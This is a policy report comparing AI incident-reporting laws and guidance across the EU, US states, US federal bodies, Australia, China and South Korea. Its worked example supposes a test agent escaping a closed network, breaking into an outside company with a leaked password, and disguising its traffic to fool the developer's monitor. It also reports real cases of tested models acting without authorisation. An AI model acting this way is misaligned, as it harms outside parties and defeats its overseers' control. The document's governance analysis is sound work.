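# Mandatory reporting of AI incidents and the pressure to narrow it

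## What an incident reporting duty consists of

Mandatory AI incident reporting is a legal duty on a company to tell a public authority when an AI system it builds or runs causes harm or, under some laws, nearly causes it. Airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices in the United States already have duties of this type. The case for extending them to AI rests on the limits of testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure, so governments need some way to learn about harm that arises in use. Private companies now hold most of that knowledge, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

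Duties to report AI incidents are recent. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order requiring manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance systems to report crashes. China followed in 2023 with a regulation requiring providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, and New York adopted California's term in a law that applies from 2027. Scholars disagree on how many jurisdictions have such duties. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha,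 Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts no AI-specific duty outside the EU, California and New York, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes China. The count depends on whether a duty to report illegal content is considered a duty to report incidents.

### The parts of a duty

Any reporting duty has to specify who must report, to whom, which events they must report, what information they must include, the deadline, who may read the report, and what the penalty is for failing to report.

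Lawmakers usually put the duty on the company, because it has the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers have full access to their own systems and know which tools they have connected to them. But a company knows only what its monitors catch or what people tell it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A duty that binds only a model's developer can therefore miss failures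 in products that other firms have built on the model.

The choice of recipient affects how frank the reports are. A regulator can punish a company based on its reports, and people who fear punishment disclose less. For that reason, NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the US aviation regulator's confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other staff. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may prefer not to receive reports that reflect badly on itself.

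The reporting threshold is the condition an event must meet before the law requires a report. A data field is an item of information on the form, either a fixed category or a box for free text. The reporting clock is the time allowed for the report and the moment from which that time runs. The starting moment can matter more than the number of days, because a deadline fifteen days after an accident may fall months before one set fifteen days after the company concludes that its system caused the accident. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest phased reports, in which the company sends a short notice soon after discovery and may amend it as its investigation proceeds.

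Current AI laws are weakest on public access to reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reports under the EU's Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to pool or publish them, and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure. A mandatory scheme differs from a voluntary one because failing to report carries the threat of legal consequences. A duty can also exist in law without producing any reports in practice, so the scoring scheme in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate tests for a legal obligation to report and for official records of specific incidents that an authority has received or handled.

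### Four uses of a report

A report meant for early warning has to arrive quickly, and it needs to include little more than which system was involved, what happened, whether it is still happening, and whom to call. Accountability requires names, dates and enough evidence to establish whether the company broke a rule. Learning from an incident's causes takes far more information. To find out why an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) deleted a database, an investigator has to see the agent's logs, its instructions and the permissions it had. In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, such failures can come from the system's training, its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page), or its own errors (such as misreading a request).

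Accountability and learning are conflicting aims for a reporting scheme. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, found that schemes built for both are rare, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. There is some evidence that schemes with only one of these aims can work. For accountability, Wei and Heim cite research in which mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general was associated with a 10.1% fall in consumer complaints of identity theft, possibly because companies grew more careful. For learning, Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, describe how New York State used hospital reports to write new protocols to prevent operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a drop this small could be due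 to chance.

The remaining use, measuring trends, makes an unusual demand. A regulator can act on one alarming report, but a trend takes many reports made in the same way, and it takes something to divide them by. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people report, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. In the simplest case these multiply:

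*N* = *p* × *E* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of reports, *p* the share of harmful events that anyone reports, *E* the amount of use, and *r* the harm per unit of use. A regulator wants to know *r* and sees *N*. If *p* stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out of the comparison:

*N*₂ / *N*₁ = (*E*₂ / *E*₁) × (*r*₂ / *r*₁)

A scheme that catches only a fifth of all events can still show whether systems are getting safer, as long as it keeps catching a fifth and somebody knows *E*, the exposure denominator. If the authority changes the threshold or the form, *p* changes too, and the earlier and later figures are no longer directly comparable. Statisticians call this a break in the series.

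A denominator can reverse the trend that incident counts show. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to about 4 million in 2025, but conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. In the researchers' own uncertainty model, the probability that use grew while risk per conversation fell was only 58.6%.

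### Harm and near misses

A widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health, which includes mental health;
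- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, under which the OECD also places financial loss.

The OECD calls an event an AI incident only if harm has happened. If an event or circumstance could plausibly lead to harm but has not, the OECD calls it an AI hazard. Hazards include near misses, such as when a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a medicine and a pharmacist notices. They also include circumstances in which nothing has gone wrong yet, such as a flaw in a system's design.

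Other bodies define incidents differently. Wei and Heim include near misses and use "hazard" for a dangerous condition in the system itself. Combining incident counts from two sources may therefore mix different kinds of events. The laws mostly follow the OECD in counting an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, although California's list includes one type of deception by a model even if it harmed nobody.

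Safety researchers value near misses because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If a scheme requires reports only after serious harm, regulators therefore miss most of the incidents they could learn from. It is unclear whether the proportions are similar in AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting the data on AI near misses needed to find out.

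### What public databases can and cannot see

Most of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from databases that volunteers and international bodies have built from press coverage. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took aviation as the model, reasoning that an industry that records its failures stops repeating them. Members of the public submit media reports to the database, and editors review them. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI databases have nothing comparable to the specialist teams who investigate each aviation accident.

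The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does not currently use human submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then article by article, and the event gets the most common classification among its articles. The OECD does not independently verify the articles and acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards. It changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match.

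Both databases depend on journalists finding the story. They over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that builds slowly or is spread thinly over many people. A near miss that shows up only in a company's logs never reaches them. They also usually lack the technical details that would explain a failure and any figure for how much people use the system.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage data that there were millions of harmful chatbot conversations a year, but they found only two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve were general stories rather than single cases. Two of these, an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm, account for nearly all of the jump in the implied number of harmful conversations,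 from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. In the OECD's monitor, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The news had mostly picked up deaths and lawsuits. Analyses of the monitor's contents also need caution. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures media attention.

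Mandatory reporting brings in more reports. New York's mandatory hospital scheme recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, Dixon and Frase report, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the same state over a similar period. Part of that gap may exist because the voluntary scheme asks only for cases of death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. It then recorded 522 crashes in under two years once its reporting order was in force. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and the number of such vehicles was growing. Still, differences this large are hard to explain by definitions alone.

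### How high a threshold, how much detail

Whether a duty yields such data depends mainly on two choices. One is how high to set the threshold for reporting. If companies must report only deaths or disasters, the authority receives a handful of reports, enough for accountability but too few to show trends. If the threshold is low, reports may overwhelm the staff who read them, while companies spend time describing trivial incidents. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what they want to achieve and set the threshold accordingly. The threshold's exact wording matters as much as its height. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach reporting laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei and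 Heim cite.

The other choice is how much detail to demand. Reporters can use free text to explain a cause that the form's designers did not foresee, but free text is hard to count. Fixed categories are easy to count but can hide whatever does not fit them. The OECD's proposed common form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) urges governments to align their forms before the schemes start, because aligning them later would be costly.

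Each report takes a company time to complete, and each field adds to that time, so the duty is heaviest when the threshold is low and the form is long. A government can lighten the duty by raising the threshold, but then some events go unreported. If it cuts fields instead, the events are still counted, but analysts lose information they need to sort and compare them.

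## Which events the laws require companies to report

The AI laws enacted so far mostly require companies to report only after serious harm. Most rules that would also cover harmless failures are voluntary guidance or proposals that no legislature has passed.

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI agent whose model is large enough to fall under California's SB 53. The developer has told the agent to solve programming problems inside a closed network. The agent reaches the internet through a misconfigured gateway, uses a leaked password to log in to an outside logistics company's servers, and copies files that are useful for its task. The logistics company spends a few days cleaning up, and nobody is hurt.

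Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half of these actions reached an outside party.

### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate incident duties. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Both duties use the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

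- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but qualifiers such as "irreversible" make it narrower. If engineers repair a power cut within hours, a provider could argue that the disruption to critical infrastructure was not irreversible. The item on fundamental rights has no such qualifier, so on its face it could cover a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant, even without injury or loss of property. Every item requires an actual outcome, so a near miss is not a serious incident.

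The word "indirectly" matters because most high-risk systems advise people instead of acting by themselves. Article 73 required the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September, with a consultation open until November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft defines causation as indirect when a person relies on the system's output and then makes a decision that causes harm. In one of its examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. If the Act covered only direct harm, the provider could blame the doctor and report nothing. Covering indirect harm prevents this, but the provider then depends on the hospital to learn what the doctor decided and why.

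*Article 73*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines that vary with the harm. The provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of laws protecting individuals that affects people in several member states. The time can also run from when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware, so the deadline for the company that built the software may start when a hospital learns of the incident.

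Two weeks is often too short to find a cause, so a provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must investigate without delay, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product safety, in the member state where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and the national authorities must notify the Commission immediately.

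For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to certain other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. If an AI diagnostic device contributes to a patient's death, the manufacturer reports it under the rules for medical devices. This spares companies from reporting the same death twice, but it also means that AI Act reports will omit some of the worst harms.

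Article 73 would not cover the escaped agent. A general programming agent is not a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, and Article 60 makes serious incidents during such testing reportable in the same way, but the developer in the example meant to test in a closed network. Even if neither exclusion applied, a few copied files would be unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The EU has also postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

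Article 55 comes closer. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. It sets no number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which companies can sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory's deadline for its first report depends on what happened:

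- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company, whether by a thief or by the model itself;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

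The five-day category fits the break-in at the logistics company best, but a reluctant developer could make two arguments against reporting. First, Article 3(49) does not list cyberattacks, so an attack that does no serious harm may be reportable under the Code without being a serious incident under the Act. Second, the model was unreleased, and the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, although the Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, including development. A cautious signatory to the Code would report within five days, while a company that had not signed could argue that Article 55 did not require it to report at all.

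### California and New York

SB 53 binds frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take one of four forms:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
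- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

Two of these forms, on weights and on loss of control, require a death or an injury, and an injury to one person is enough. The threshold for catastrophic risk is much higher. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human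 oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion; or escaping the control of its developer or user. An incident that injures no one could therefore qualify if it causes enough property damage.

ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) narrows the catastrophic risk category further by excluding lawful federal government activity, risks from information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A California State Assembly committee analysis adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. If a model's failure cut a company's market value by two billion dollars but destroyed little property, the loss would not meet the threshold.

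Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A thief can run the copied model without the developer's safeguards for years, and a report made after the harm is much less useful as a warning. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

Only the provision on deception covers conduct that has harmed nobody, and its conditions are strict. The model must have deceived the developer, so deceiving a user, a bank or an outside company does not count. The deception must also have targeted the developer's controls or monitoring. If a model lies to its overseers in a test designed to see whether it would, the researchers need not report the result. Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and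 an outsider would struggle to check it without the model's logs.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the Office of Emergency Services must also set up a way for members of the public to report such incidents. Public reports could reveal failures that a developer's own monitors miss, though an outsider will rarely be able to tell whether a model deceived its developer.

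SB 53 applies during internal testing, so the developer in the invented case would not be excused because the agent was unreleased. It probably would be excused because nobody was killed or hurt and the damage is far below a billion dollars, unless the agent deceived it. The provision on deception covers only deception of the developer, so using a leaked password to deceive the logistics company does not count. The provision might apply if the agent had also disguised its network traffic so that the developer's monitor classified it as routine activity. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not help, because the developer was testing programming skill. However, the developer could still conclude that one episode of disguised traffic did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

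New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she said the period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred. An oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. As in California, the company would not have to report the escaped agent, because the event falls below the threshold.

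Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Mengesha and colleagues do not list it among the laws that require companies to report incidents, but their count may predate it. All three states' laws could lose their effect if Congress passes a federal replacement.

### A federal demand, voluntary guidance and bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. The White House tried to fill the gap in October 2026, when its new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies report security incidents involving their models. The force's name follows President Trump's order that the executive branch replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ASPI, *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports*, 2026). Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the news of the demand on 9 October in *Anthropic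 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, after Anthropic had disclosed incidents involving government systems.

In one of those incidents, an Anthropic model under test submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website in August, after submitting one in May. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Since this episode helped to prompt the demand, the task force evidently expects companies to report events that involve neither physical harm nor a break-in. The invented case is more serious, so a company that took the demand literally would report it at once.

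It is unclear whether companies must comply. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes the demand as an instruction to report rogue-agent cases immediately or face consequences, and as the first binding message to the industry. UA.News notes that the account it relays specifies no sanctions and no way to check compliance. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, put "action" in quotation marks when describing this first step by the task force.

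The doubts are reasonable, because a US agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. In late September Trump had signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies and rejected new federal rules. A week after the task force's demand, three federal agencies said that sharing much the same information was voluntary. Companies may comply anyway, because the federal government can put pressure on them in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, was already investigating several of them over safety risks. But a company that didn't report an incident would be in a much weaker legal position under California law, if the incident met the state's threshold, than under the federal demand.

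The three agencies are NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity). Their guidance of 16 October has the broadest definition of any text discussed here. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the agent's task or ensuring human oversight. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

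This definition fills a gap in ordinary cybersecurity rules, which treat a computer system or its data as the target of an attack. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. An event can be both a cyberattack and a control incident, as when an agent hacks into another company, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment.

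The invented break-in is a control incident because the agent left the closed network without being told to. It counts even though the gateway was badly configured, since the guidance expressly includes cases in which an agent exploits a weakness that human error introduced. If a monitor had stopped the agent at the gateway, the event would probably have been a near miss. The guidance also concentrates on testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that it is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

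The case would be harder if the developer had told the agent to break into a simulated company, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the test to the real internet. Suppose the agent then attacked a real company, taking it for part of the simulation. The developer told it to break into a company's servers, but not this company's. On a narrow reading of the definition, the agent carried out its instructions and the fault lies with the set-up. On a broader reading, the agent went outside its intended task, so the definition covers the incident. Companies that favour the narrow reading would report fewer control incidents than others, even if their agents behaved identically.

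The guidance also excludes actions that an adversary caused. If a malicious instruction hidden in a web page leads an agent to break into the logistics company, the agencies treat the break-in as instructed. They treat the actions of an agent built on a deliberately sabotaged model the same way. This separates the agent's own failures from attacks by outsiders, which helps researchers measure how often agents disobey. The TechRadar article objects that the exclusion creates a blind spot for victims. Its author's company sells security services to potential victims, but the objection has force because the logistics company suffers the same intrusion whether or not an adversary caused it. The exclusion also makes the category depend on the cause, which an investigation may take weeks to establish while the developer has to decide whom to notify.

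The agencies advise developers to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including companies it only passed through on the way to its target. They say developers should then meet any legal reporting duties and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. They also advise telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The National Law Review article, by a lawyer who serves on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they do, ignoring the guidance could count against a company in court, although no regulator could fine it for doing so.

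Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a binding rule that would also reach events without harm. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported its introduction on 25 June 2026. Moran's announcement, reprinted as Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists these triggers:

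- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft;
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself;
- other dangers, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Several of these events are not incidents in the OECD's sense. Moran's bill would make the discovery of a dangerous capability reportable, even if it came from a routine test in which the model behaved as its testers wished. It would also cover attempts, which include many near misses, and the theft of model weights even if it caused no injury.

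A developer would have seven days from discovering the danger to report it to the Commerce Department, and would have to update the report as it learned more. The department would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious cases within 48 hours. It would also choose which models the law covers and set detailed thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. These decisions could narrow the bill's broad list of reportable events in practice. The escaped agent would probably be reportable as an attempt to evade oversight if the department had already designated its model, but it might not yet have designated an unreleased model.

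A rival proposal in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The reporting requirement is now in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped to get the bill a hearing in November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Depending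 on the final definition, that could extend their duties to the whole country or replace them with something narrower. A separate Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Australia, China and South Korea

Australia's government announced in September 2026 that it wants AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. ASPI, an Australian think tank, cites ABC News for the plan and adds that the government hoped to introduce legislation by the end of the year. OpenAI had already apologised to Australia for unauthorised access to a government system and for its delay in reporting it.

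A legal duty to tell the victim would be new among the rules compared here, since neither Article 73 nor SB 53 contains one. Without that duty, the logistics company in the invented case might never learn why somebody logged in to its servers, and it could not check whether the agent had left anything behind. Australia's plan would apparently cover the case, because the plan concerns rogue agents rather than injuries. The text of the legislation will determine the threshold, the deadline and the treatment of failed attempts.

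China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to report it to the authorities, stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. The provider must act promptly, but the measures set no specific deadline. These duties apply even if the content has harmed nobody. The measures cover services offered to the public in China and exempt systems that a company is developing but has not opened to the public. They would not cover the escaped agent, because copying a company's files is not illegal content and the agent was still being tested. China's general cybersecurity rules could still apply to the break-in.

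South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of systems above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks, and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can learn from these results whether a company has a working process, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular failure. A developer could handle the escaped agent through its internal process without sending a separate notice.

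### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Trigger | Harm required | Near misses covered | Internal testing covered | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (main high-risk rules postponed) | Serious incident | Yes, one of four outcomes | No | Only testing in real-world conditions | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
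| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the voluntary Code of Practice | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes in the Act; not always in the Code | No | Arguable in the Act; yes in the Code | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Only through the provision on deception | Yes | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police |
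| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | As in California | As in California | Yes | 72 hours | State oversight office |
| US Super Intelligence Force (legal force unclear) | Rogue-agent and security incidents | No | Unclear | Yes | Immediately | Federal authorities |
| US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (voluntary) | Control incident | No | Yes | Yes | No fixed period | Affected parties; centres at NIST and the NSA |
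| US, Moran's bill (not passed) | Listed dangerous behaviour, capabilities and breaches | No | Yes, in part | Yes, for designated models | 7 days from discovery | Commerce Department |
| Australia (proposal) | Rogue-agent incident | Apparently not | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Affected organisation; Australian Signals Directorate |
| China, generative AI measures (in force) | Illegal content | No | No | No | Promptly | Relevant authorities |
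| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force) | None for single incidents | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Ministry of Science and ICT receives results of risk management |

Except for China's content rule, the rules that cover more events have less legal force. The federal guidance covers the escaped agent and even a failed escape, but developers don't have to follow it. California's rule is enforceable, but it probably doesn't require the developer to report the escape. The EU's Article 55 is the most likely to impose a binding duty, but whether it does depends on how much legal weight the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches carries.

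The mismatch is partly defensible on practical grounds. If a law penalises companies for failing to report an event, companies must be able to recognise the event and courts must be able to verify it, and a death is easier to verify than a "significant uninstructed action". Voluntary guidance can use vaguer terms because nobody is fined for misreading them. But this does not explain why California requires companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only after an injury, since theft is at least as easy to recognise as the deception that the same law covers.

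### When the clock starts

Suppose the agent broke into the logistics company on 1 March, and the event met each rule's threshold. On 20 March the company complained to the developer about suspicious logins from its network, and on 2 April the developer confirmed from its logs that the agent was responsible.

New York's 72 hours, counted from the developer's determination, would end on 5 April. The Code of Practice allows five days from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so the report would be due on 7 April if the developer had no earlier grounds to suspect the agent. Moran's seven days from discovery would end on 9 April. California's 15 days would end on 4 April if the complaint counts as discovery of a critical safety incident, or on 17 April if discovery requires confirmation. Article 73 would also set a latest date of 4 April, counted from the complaint, but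 the developer would have to report immediately once it thought its agent was reasonably likely to be the cause.

Each of these deadlines starts only after the company learns of the event. Legislators have little choice, since a company cannot report what it does not know about, but this gives companies with weak monitoring more time to report after an event than those with good monitoring. The TechRadar article reports that Anthropic said a false tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Under a rule that allowed 72 hours from discovery, a report on day 75 would have been on time.

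## What a report must contain

A developer could satisfy California's law with a report of a few sentences. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's reporting form to include four things: the date of the critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it had to do with internal use of a frontier model.

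Suppose the developer in the invented case decides that its agent's escape is reportable because the agent disguised its network traffic to get past the developer's monitor. In its report, the developer could give the date as 1 March, state that the model deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, add that an agent under test had reached an outside company's servers, and answer yes to the question about internal use. State officials would learn that something serious had happened, but not which model the agent ran on, what tools it had, what it copied, or whether the developer had closed the gateway.

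The four items are a minimum. The Office of Emergency Services can add fields, and a developer can volunteer details. Because the developer has to explain why the incident qualifies, officials can sort reports into the law's four kinds of incident. They can also use the question about internal use to identify failures inside companies, which databases built from news stories rarely contain. But the list has no field for the model's version, the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, the cause or the developer's response, so officials learn these things only if the developer chooses to mention them.

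### What the EU and the OECD want to know

The European Commission has issued two reporting templates, a draft for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the notice that accompanied the high-risk draft, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission wanted its approach to line up with the OECD's common reporting framework. The forms still differ a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with the OECD's framework and with a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Dixon and Frase want every report, including those on near misses, to have the same components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context.

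The Commission wants reports to identify the system by its number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. Sidhu and colleagues cite the template for general-purpose models for these fields, but they suit a high-risk product better. A batch number helps trace a faulty machine, but a chatbot that people use through a website doesn't have one. The OECD puts more weight on how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and whether several systems interacted. Dixon and Frase want companies to supply technical documentation, such as model cards (developers' standard descriptions of their models).

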